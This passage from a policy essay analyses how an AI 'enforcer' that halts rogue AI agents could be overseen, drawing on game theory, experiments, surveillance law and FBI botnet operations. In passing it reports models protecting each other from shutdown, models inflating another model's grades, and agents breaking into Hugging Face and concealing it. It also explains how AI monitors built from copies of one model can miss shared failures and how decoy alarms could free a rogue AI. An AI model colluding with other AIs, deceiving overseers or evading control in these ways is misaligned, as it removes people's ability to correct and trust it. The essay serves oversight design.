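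An enforcer could make peace easier by reducing an AI's chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and in which each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 40 percent of the original total to each side, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than that. If an enforcer raised the humans' chance of winning to 90 percent, fighting would be worth only 8 percent to the AI. Humans could then offer the AI much less, but they would still have to offer it something and keep their word.

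The model also treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this is plausible for copies that have identical goals and can coordinate. If AIs did act as one player, an enforcer built from the same AI model as the rogue AIs might join them. Experiments in which models protected one another from shutdown make that a reasonable worry. If AIs had different goals, some might side with people, and the danger would be smaller than the model implies.

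*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law would still permit people to switch off an AI that had rights, provided they followed fair procedures, because the law already balances one party's rights against another's. This answers some experts' fear that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch. The paper adds that AIs may be less inclined to cooperate if people can delete them at will. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm. Both arguments favour pausing an AI before resorting to deletion, although a long pause could still make it lose its contracts.

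Companies might also hesitate to invest in an AI that keeps its own earnings. In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 44), Salib discussed whether companies could profitably build AIs with rights.

### When people punish cooperators

Experiments with people give some support to the idea that punishing cooperators undermines cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 16 pools of participants around the world. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every group member. Players ended the round with 32 tokens each if everyone contributed everything and 20 each if nobody contributed. A player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

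In one version, players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Without punishment, a player who keeps all 20 tokens earns 12 more than if they had contributed them. Punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if it takes at least 12 more tokens from free riders than from contributors. If both lose the same amount, free riders still come out 12 tokens ahead.

Some participant pools punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this cancelled the benefit of punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who tended to cooperate quickly, with those in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many of whom paid to punish people more generous than themselves. Herrmann and colleagues found this more often in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule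 of law. With only 16 pools, that pattern cannot establish the cause.

The players lost only some of their earnings, and they were punishing their equals. An AI enforcer would have far more power than the systems it policed, and most of its wrongful punishments would be accidental. But punishment lowers a cooperator's payoff in the same way whether it results from spite or from a false positive.

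### Language models in similar games

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested language models in a 15-round game with seven agents. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the group that allowed punishments and rewards, an agent could spend one token to deduct three from another member or to give another member one.

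Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in a similar earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, contributed only 5.4 and chose the group with sanctions 28 percent of the time. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, always chose that group when run at its medium setting but contributed only about 11 tokens, so the possibility of punishment did not ensure full cooperation.

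People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, and Llama hardly punished at all. Llama agents may have contributed for reasons other than fear of punishment, although a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models only five times and two models only once. They warn against treating the results as evidence of real intentions.

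Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play the game used by Herrmann and colleagues. People's contributions fell over the rounds, but the models' stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. If so, punishing such a model may do little to change what it does next. The paper is a working draft about one family of fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about AI systems in general. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game closer to enforcement, in which a third party can pay to punish someone else's bad behaviour.

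Teo's results also cast doubt on the assumption that AIs plan ahead. When he told the models which round was the last, they did not start to defect in that round, although nobody could punish them afterwards. But he cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. If capable agents behave like those models, scheduling an AI's retirement could weaken deterrence, because an AI that expects to be deleted soon has little future trade to lose.

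These games are very weak evidence of how a capable agent would respond to an enforcer. The models risked losing tokens in a written exercise rather than being deleted, and they had no way to escape, hide evidence or disable whoever punished them. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and they might have behaved differently under different instructions.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had more freedom and more realistic tools. They were not very cooperative, and they risked only their scores, but many of them wrongly expected to be disqualified, and that expectation seems to have encouraged both concealment and attack. The agent in the deterrence model also acts on the value of s it expects. An enforcer's owners would therefore need to make few mistakes and give the systems it polices good reason to believe that mistakes are rare.

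## Who oversees the enforcer, and under what law

An enforcer's owners benefit from claiming that it rarely makes mistakes, so the claim is credible only if someone independent checks it. But that overseer may also be careless, biased or corrupt. A second overseer could watch the first, and then someone would have to watch the second.

### Hurwicz on guarding the guardians

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared two ancient views on whether guards need guarding. The Roman poet Juvenal suggested that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because nobody can trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard at all. Anyone who says that a properly aligned enforcer would need no oversight shares Glaucon's view.

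Hurwicz agreed with neither. He accepted that nobody has an endless supply of guards, and that guarding capacity may run out even if each guard watches several others. But he noted that people enforce many rules fairly well, and he gave several reasons why the chain of guards can end.

Some punishments need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or prestige to discourage it in others. Voters can throw out the supervisors of corrupt officials, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the officials honest. Those officials also police the voters, so the chain of oversight forms a loop. Hurwicz also described a smaller loop, in which guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard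 2.

Self-interest alone can also be enough. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials then ran a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

A loop of guards works if each guard can see what the next one does, has the power to respond, and does better by responding than by keeping quiet. The last condition is the hardest to arrange. Suppose an official gains 100 by misusing an enforcer, but would lose that and a further 300 if an inspector exposed him. He would pay her up to 400 for her silence. If she earns only 50 for reporting him, she does better by taking the bribe, unless somebody is likely to catch her too. A heavier penalty for the official does not solve this, because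 it also raises the bribe he is willing to pay. A larger reward for the inspector would help, and so would a second inspector whom the official does not know about.

### AI systems as guards

AI systems are good at monitoring other AI systems because they can read every line those systems write, which no human inspector has time to do. Their owners can also give them the power to respond. Their motive to report what they find is less certain. The officials in Hurwicz's sting wanted promotion, but a copy of an AI model has no career. It will report another system only if its training gave it a reliable tendency to do so, and the models in the OpenBrain tests sometimes inflated another model's grades instead.

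Guards with similar designs can also miss each other's mistakes. Suppose three guards watch each other in a loop, and each notices 90 percent of ordinary misconduct by the guard it watches. Suppose also that all three are copies of one model, which learned in training to treat every agent with a certain company's signature as safe. Guard 1 will then let through a rogue agent with that signature, guard 2 will find nothing wrong with guard 1's decision, and guard 3 will find nothing wrong with guard 2's. The detection rate for this mistake would be close to zero, even with thirty guards. Guards from different developers should do better, but probably by less than one would hope, because leading models share many errors.

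At least one guard in the loop should therefore be something other than an AI, such as a person, a simple program or a physical switch. If it is a person, AI guards can still do most of the reading for her, as long as she also chooses some of the cases herself. Voters make good final guards for a public enforcer because nobody can replace them with copies of one another. But they act only every few years and only on what they know, and the enforcer's owners will want to keep its methods secret so that rogue AIs don't learn them.

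### Milliseconds to stop, half an hour to review

Human guards are slow, while Nvidia claims that its platform acts in milliseconds. Suppose an enforcer suppresses 1,000 agents a day, about as many as the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged in one sweep. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each, the reviews take 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. With reviewers working five days a week, covering all seven days would take about 88 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

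If the employer puts only 40 reviewers on duty, each day they handle 640 cases and the backlog grows by 360. After 30 days, 10,800 agents are waiting, and an agent that joins the queue then will wait about 17 days. The cheapest way to shorten the queue is to spend less time on each case.

Human review of automated decisions can become a formality, as seems to have happened at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's software picked out claims for its doctors to reject, and that over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine treatment. At that pace, one person could confirm 1,000 suppressions of AI systems in 20 minutes, and the records would accurately show that a human had reviewed every one.

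People also defer to machines when they have time to think. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simplified flight simulator in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had an automated aid that was usually right. When the instruments contradicted its advice, they followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, although the researchers had told them the instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to mention a problem, they responded correctly in 59 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for participants who had only the instruments.

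Deference to automated systems can kill people in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. An operator could have stopped the launch, but had very little time and no good reason, based on the screen alone, to doubt the system's identification of the target.

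Reviewers of an AI enforcer could also clear agents too readily. At 16 cases a shift, the reviewer in the example would see a real rogue AI about once every six shifts. If she cleared every agent without looking, she would be right 99 percent of the time, and her record would look excellent until an agent she had released did serious damage. Airport screeners have the same problem with bags, so some airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An enforcer's overseers could similarly plant test cases, some guilty and some innocent.

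### Approval, holds and audits

Requiring approval before every suppression gives owners the best protection, but it also gives a rogue AI time to copy itself. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes 16 during a four-hour wait and 4,096 during a twelve-hour wait. Prior approval therefore makes most sense for irreversible steps that can wait, such as deleting an agent that the enforcer has already isolated.

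With a temporary hold, the enforcer pauses the agent at once and people review the case afterwards. Much then depends on what happens if nobody reviews the case in time. Suppose the law frees every paused agent after 24 hours unless a reviewer confirms the hold, and reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day. A rogue AI that set off 10,000 false alarms about other agents would have about a nine in ten chance of going free if reviewers took the cases in random order. If the law instead keeps every agent on hold until someone reviews its case, the rogue AI stays paused, but so do the agents of thousands of innocent owners.

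A reasonable compromise is to release an unreviewed agent with fewer permissions. It could read files and answer questions, for example, but not copy itself, send money or open new connections. Reviewers could also start with the cases where the evidence is strongest or where a delay would do the most harm, so that a hospital's agents do not have to wait behind ten thousand decoys.

Auditing suppressions afterwards comes too late to help an owner who has lost a week's business, but it needs far fewer people and is good at finding patterns. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 suppressions are deliberate abuses and auditors examine 100 at random, which takes about six shifts. They have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one abuse on the first day and more than a 99 percent chance within five days. Auditors should also sample the agents the enforcer left alone, because a hijacked enforcer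 may do the most harm by ignoring a rogue AI.

Auditors could also adapt Hurwicz's sting to test whether the enforcer favors its maker. They could release two identical, harmless agents that behave like rogue AIs, one appearing to belong to the enforcer's maker and the other to a competitor. If only the competitor's agent were stopped, the enforcer's owners would need to explain why.

### Dividing the powers

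None of these checks will restrain an enforcer whose commander also writes its rules, chooses the reviewers and hears the complaints. Governments try to prevent this in human police forces by giving these tasks to separate bodies, and they could do the same for an AI enforcer.

| Body | Task | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Lists the acts that justify suppression | Name individual targets |
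| Detection service | Finds suspects and presents the evidence | Suppress anything |
| Court | Approves or refuses suppression | Open cases itself |
| Operator | Carries out approved suppressions | Choose targets |
| Appeals tribunal | Hears owners and orders restoration or payment | Take instructions from the operator or the detection service |

The legislature should list the acts that justify suppressing an AI, such as breaking into a computer, evading an order to stop, or copying a model's weights without permission. A ban on "rogue AI" would leave too much to whoever interpreted the phrase. A list will still leave gaps, since a capable AI may cause harm in a way that nobody foresaw. Emergency holds, modelled on American surveillance law, could partly fill them. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a court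 within seven days. The enforcer could likewise be allowed to halt an AI at once for an act not on the list, but be required to apply to a court soon afterwards.

A judge cannot approve 1,000 holds a day any faster than a reviewer can. But the court could issue standing orders, each stating what evidence the enforcer needs, what it may do, how many agents it may stop and when the order expires. The enforcer could then act in milliseconds on instructions a judge had already read. The limit on the number of agents is essential, because otherwise nobody would notice if an order covered far more of them than the court had expected.

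Such a court might approve nearly everything. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government, received about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and refused 11. Its presiding judge offered a partial defence in 2013, reporting that the court had required substantive changes to about a quarter of the applications it handled over three months. Congress has since provided for outside experts to argue before the court in cases that raise new legal questions. A court for enforcers would benefit from a permanent advocate for the owners of the targeted systems, because the owners usually would not know about the application in time to argue against it.

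Dividing power among a detection service, a court and an appeals tribunal would provide little independent oversight if all three used the same AI model to summarise the evidence. The division would also be hard to set up across borders. Bengio's network of laboratories might supply the detection service, but the network would still need a court that every member country accepted.

### Records, expiry dates and compensation

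An appeal depends on reliable records. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can help protect them because any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. If each entry in an enforcer's log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, someone who alters Tuesday's entry must recalculate every later one. If the operator has already sent Wednesday's fingerprint to the court and the appeals tribunal, the altered log will not match the fingerprint they hold. Sending only fingerprints also keeps the enforcer's methods secret until somebody with permission opens the full record.

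Web browsers already rely on a similar method. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. Google's Chrome browser now expects new certificates to appear in public logs that nobody can rewrite undetected. However, a tamper-evident log shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the enforcer wrote it. The enforcer may have written a false entry or left out some of its actions. Auditors would need to compare the log with other evidence, such as data centre records and owners' complaints.

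The legal authority behind an enforcer should also expire, so that its supporters must regularly justify it again. Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, a surveillance law it passed in 2008, and renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. These renewals suggest that an expiry date seldom ends a power that officials find useful. It does give legislators a regular chance to add restrictions, and they would be in a stronger position to do so if a body other than the operator reported on the enforcer's results.

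The same law would need to provide for compensation, because courts may not award it otherwise. In 2015, police in Greenwood Village, Colorado, wrecked a family's house while trying to remove an armed shoplifter hiding inside. The city offered $5,000, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the owners had no constitutional right to payment because the police had been enforcing the law. Courts could likewise deny payment to the owner of a wrongly deleted agent.

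The cost of compensation could be manageable. If an enforcer wrongly paused 1,000 agents a day and each owner lost $500, the total would be $500,000 a day. Spread over the million agents the enforcer protects, that is 50 cents per agent per day, or about $183 a year. Many owners of small agents would find this too much, which would be a useful sign that the enforcer was making too many mistakes.

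Charging the operator instead would give it a strong reason to reduce false positives. But if the operator paid for every wrongful suppression and nothing for a missed rogue AI, it would lose the least money by stopping almost nothing. A fund that all owners pay into, with a smaller charge on the operator for careless mistakes, would avoid most of this problem.

### When the FBI cleaned private computers

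The closest real precedent for a lawful enforcer is a series of FBI operations that removed hackers' software from other people's computers. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email and calendar program. They left behind web shells, small files that let them return and give the server commands. Many owners removed the files, but hundreds of servers still had them in April, when the FBI deleted them without first asking the owners. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston had authorised the operation. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code* describes growing pressure on the US government at the time to do more about such attacks.

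The FBI set itself narrow limits. According to Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021), it kept copies of the web shells as evidence and sent a command through each one that was designed to make the server delete only that web shell. It did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in, and the Justice Department warned owners that they might still need to install Microsoft's patch and remove the hackers from their networks. IAPP's *FBI accessed computers to delete Microsoft Exchange hacks* (2021) reports that the FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards by emailing those whose contact details were public and asking internet providers to pass the message to the rest.

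The second operation targeted the KV botnet, which hackers working for the Chinese government used to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI obtained a court order in December 2023, and the government announced the operation at the end of January 2024. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the botnet contained hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. The FBI deleted the malicious software and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them. Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Chinese botnet used for targeting US critical infrastructure* notes that most of the routers were old models their makers no longer patched, so an ordinary update could not have protected them.

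The FBI had tested its commands on the same router models beforehand. Owners could undo the block by restarting their routers, although that left the routers open to infection again. The block is a good example of a reversible measure, but it also shows a drawback of reversibility, since some owners would have restarted their routers without knowing about the infection or the block.

Later in 2024 the FBI acted against a much larger network. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a network of more than 200,000 consumer devices in the United States and elsewhere, and reports that the hackers tried and failed to stop the operation. One set of court papers can therefore cover an action on the scale an AI enforcer would need, even when the opponent resists.

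Critics raised objections before any of these operations took place. Until 2016, a magistrate could generally authorise searches only in his or her own district. A change to Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure then allowed a single warrant for remote access to damaged computers in five or more districts. Senator Ron Wyden and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that one judge could let the government break into an enormous number of computers, most of them belonging to victims of a crime, and that the break-in might do damage. The Justice Department replied that the change only settled which judge could hear the request, and that investigators still had to show probable cause.

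The FBI's record so far favours the Justice Department, since no serious damage from the Exchange or KV operations has come to light. But an AI enforcer would have a much harder task. A hacker's web shell has no legitimate use on the server where it sits, so the FBI hardly needed to worry about false positives, whereas a rogue AI may look exactly like a legitimate payroll agent. People also had weeks to plan the Exchange operation. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on March 2, 2021, and the FBI announced its response on April 13, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours.

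### What present law covers

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but not a company that breaks into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue AI. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have let companies pursue hackers beyond their own networks, but Congress passed neither. A company may generally stop agents on its own machines, and on a customer's machines if the contract allows it, but most of what a private hunter/killer AI would be built to do is illegal.

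A government hunter would have a different legal problem. The 2016 rule applies to investigations of a computer crime, which requires a person who intended to gain access or cause damage. If nobody meant a rogue AI to break in anywhere, arguably nobody has committed the crime, and a judge might have no power to issue this kind of warrant. The government might find another legal basis in an emergency, but no court has had to decide the question. The rule also gives American judges no authority in other countries, where many of a rogue AI's copies would probably be.

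Article 14 of the AI Act sets the European Union's most detailed standard for human oversight. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, override a decision and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

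Even then, it is doubtful that Article 14 would cover an AI enforcer. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under the act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A company could plausibly describe its enforcer as a cybersecurity product. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably classify its enforcer that way.

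Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law covers developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than 0.2 and 0.6 percent of any covered company's annual revenue.

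Some of these duties could reach an enforcer that a developer runs on its own machines, such as OpenAI's Control Room. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of the most capable models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody may soon die or suffer serious injury. But a security company that sold an enforcer and developed no large models of its own would fall outside the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only the developer's compliance with this law. The law would give no right of appeal to an owner whose agent the developer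 had wrongly stopped.

Colorado's new AI law comes closer to an appeals procedure. From January 1, 2027, it covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), organisations that use such systems must give notice in advance, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must not defer to the system's output. That requirement addresses the problem Skitka and her colleagues found, although forbidding deference may not prevent it. The law protects consumers, so it would probably not help a company whose agents an enforcer had stopped. A federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the law.

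### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The companies promise four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

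The four layers are a chain of guardians of the type Hurwicz described, but the company chooses most of them. It employs the internal team and hires the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, much like the inspector in the bribery example, though it also has a reason to be strict, because its reputation with other clients is at stake.

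The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on December 3. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed that auditing still needs standards. Hiring auditors a month before settling the minimum standards is an odd order, but it may give the auditors some influence over the standards.

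The signatories also promise to keep their models from breaking into other systems "in unintended ways", Business Standard reports. This wording fits the break-in at Hugging Face well, but it fits an enforcer badly because a hunter/killer AI is designed to break into other people's computers.

### What the law leaves open

No American law or agreement in force in early December 2026 specifies who may order an enforcer to stop somebody else's AI, what evidence that person needs, or how soon the owner must get a hearing. None entitles the owner to compensation or requires an independent audit of the enforcer. Contracts settle some of these questions for companies that buy an enforcer, but they give no rights to a third party whose agent it stops by mistake.

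Congress may take up part of this in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether a national law should override state laws. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, wants to rewrite it so that state laws that offer more protection stay in force, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Her version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The other sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

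The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed something closer to an enforcement power, which would let the government halt the deployment of an AI model that posed a catastrophic risk. Officials could use that power against an identifiable company, but it would not define what they may do about a copy of the model already running on someone else's computer.
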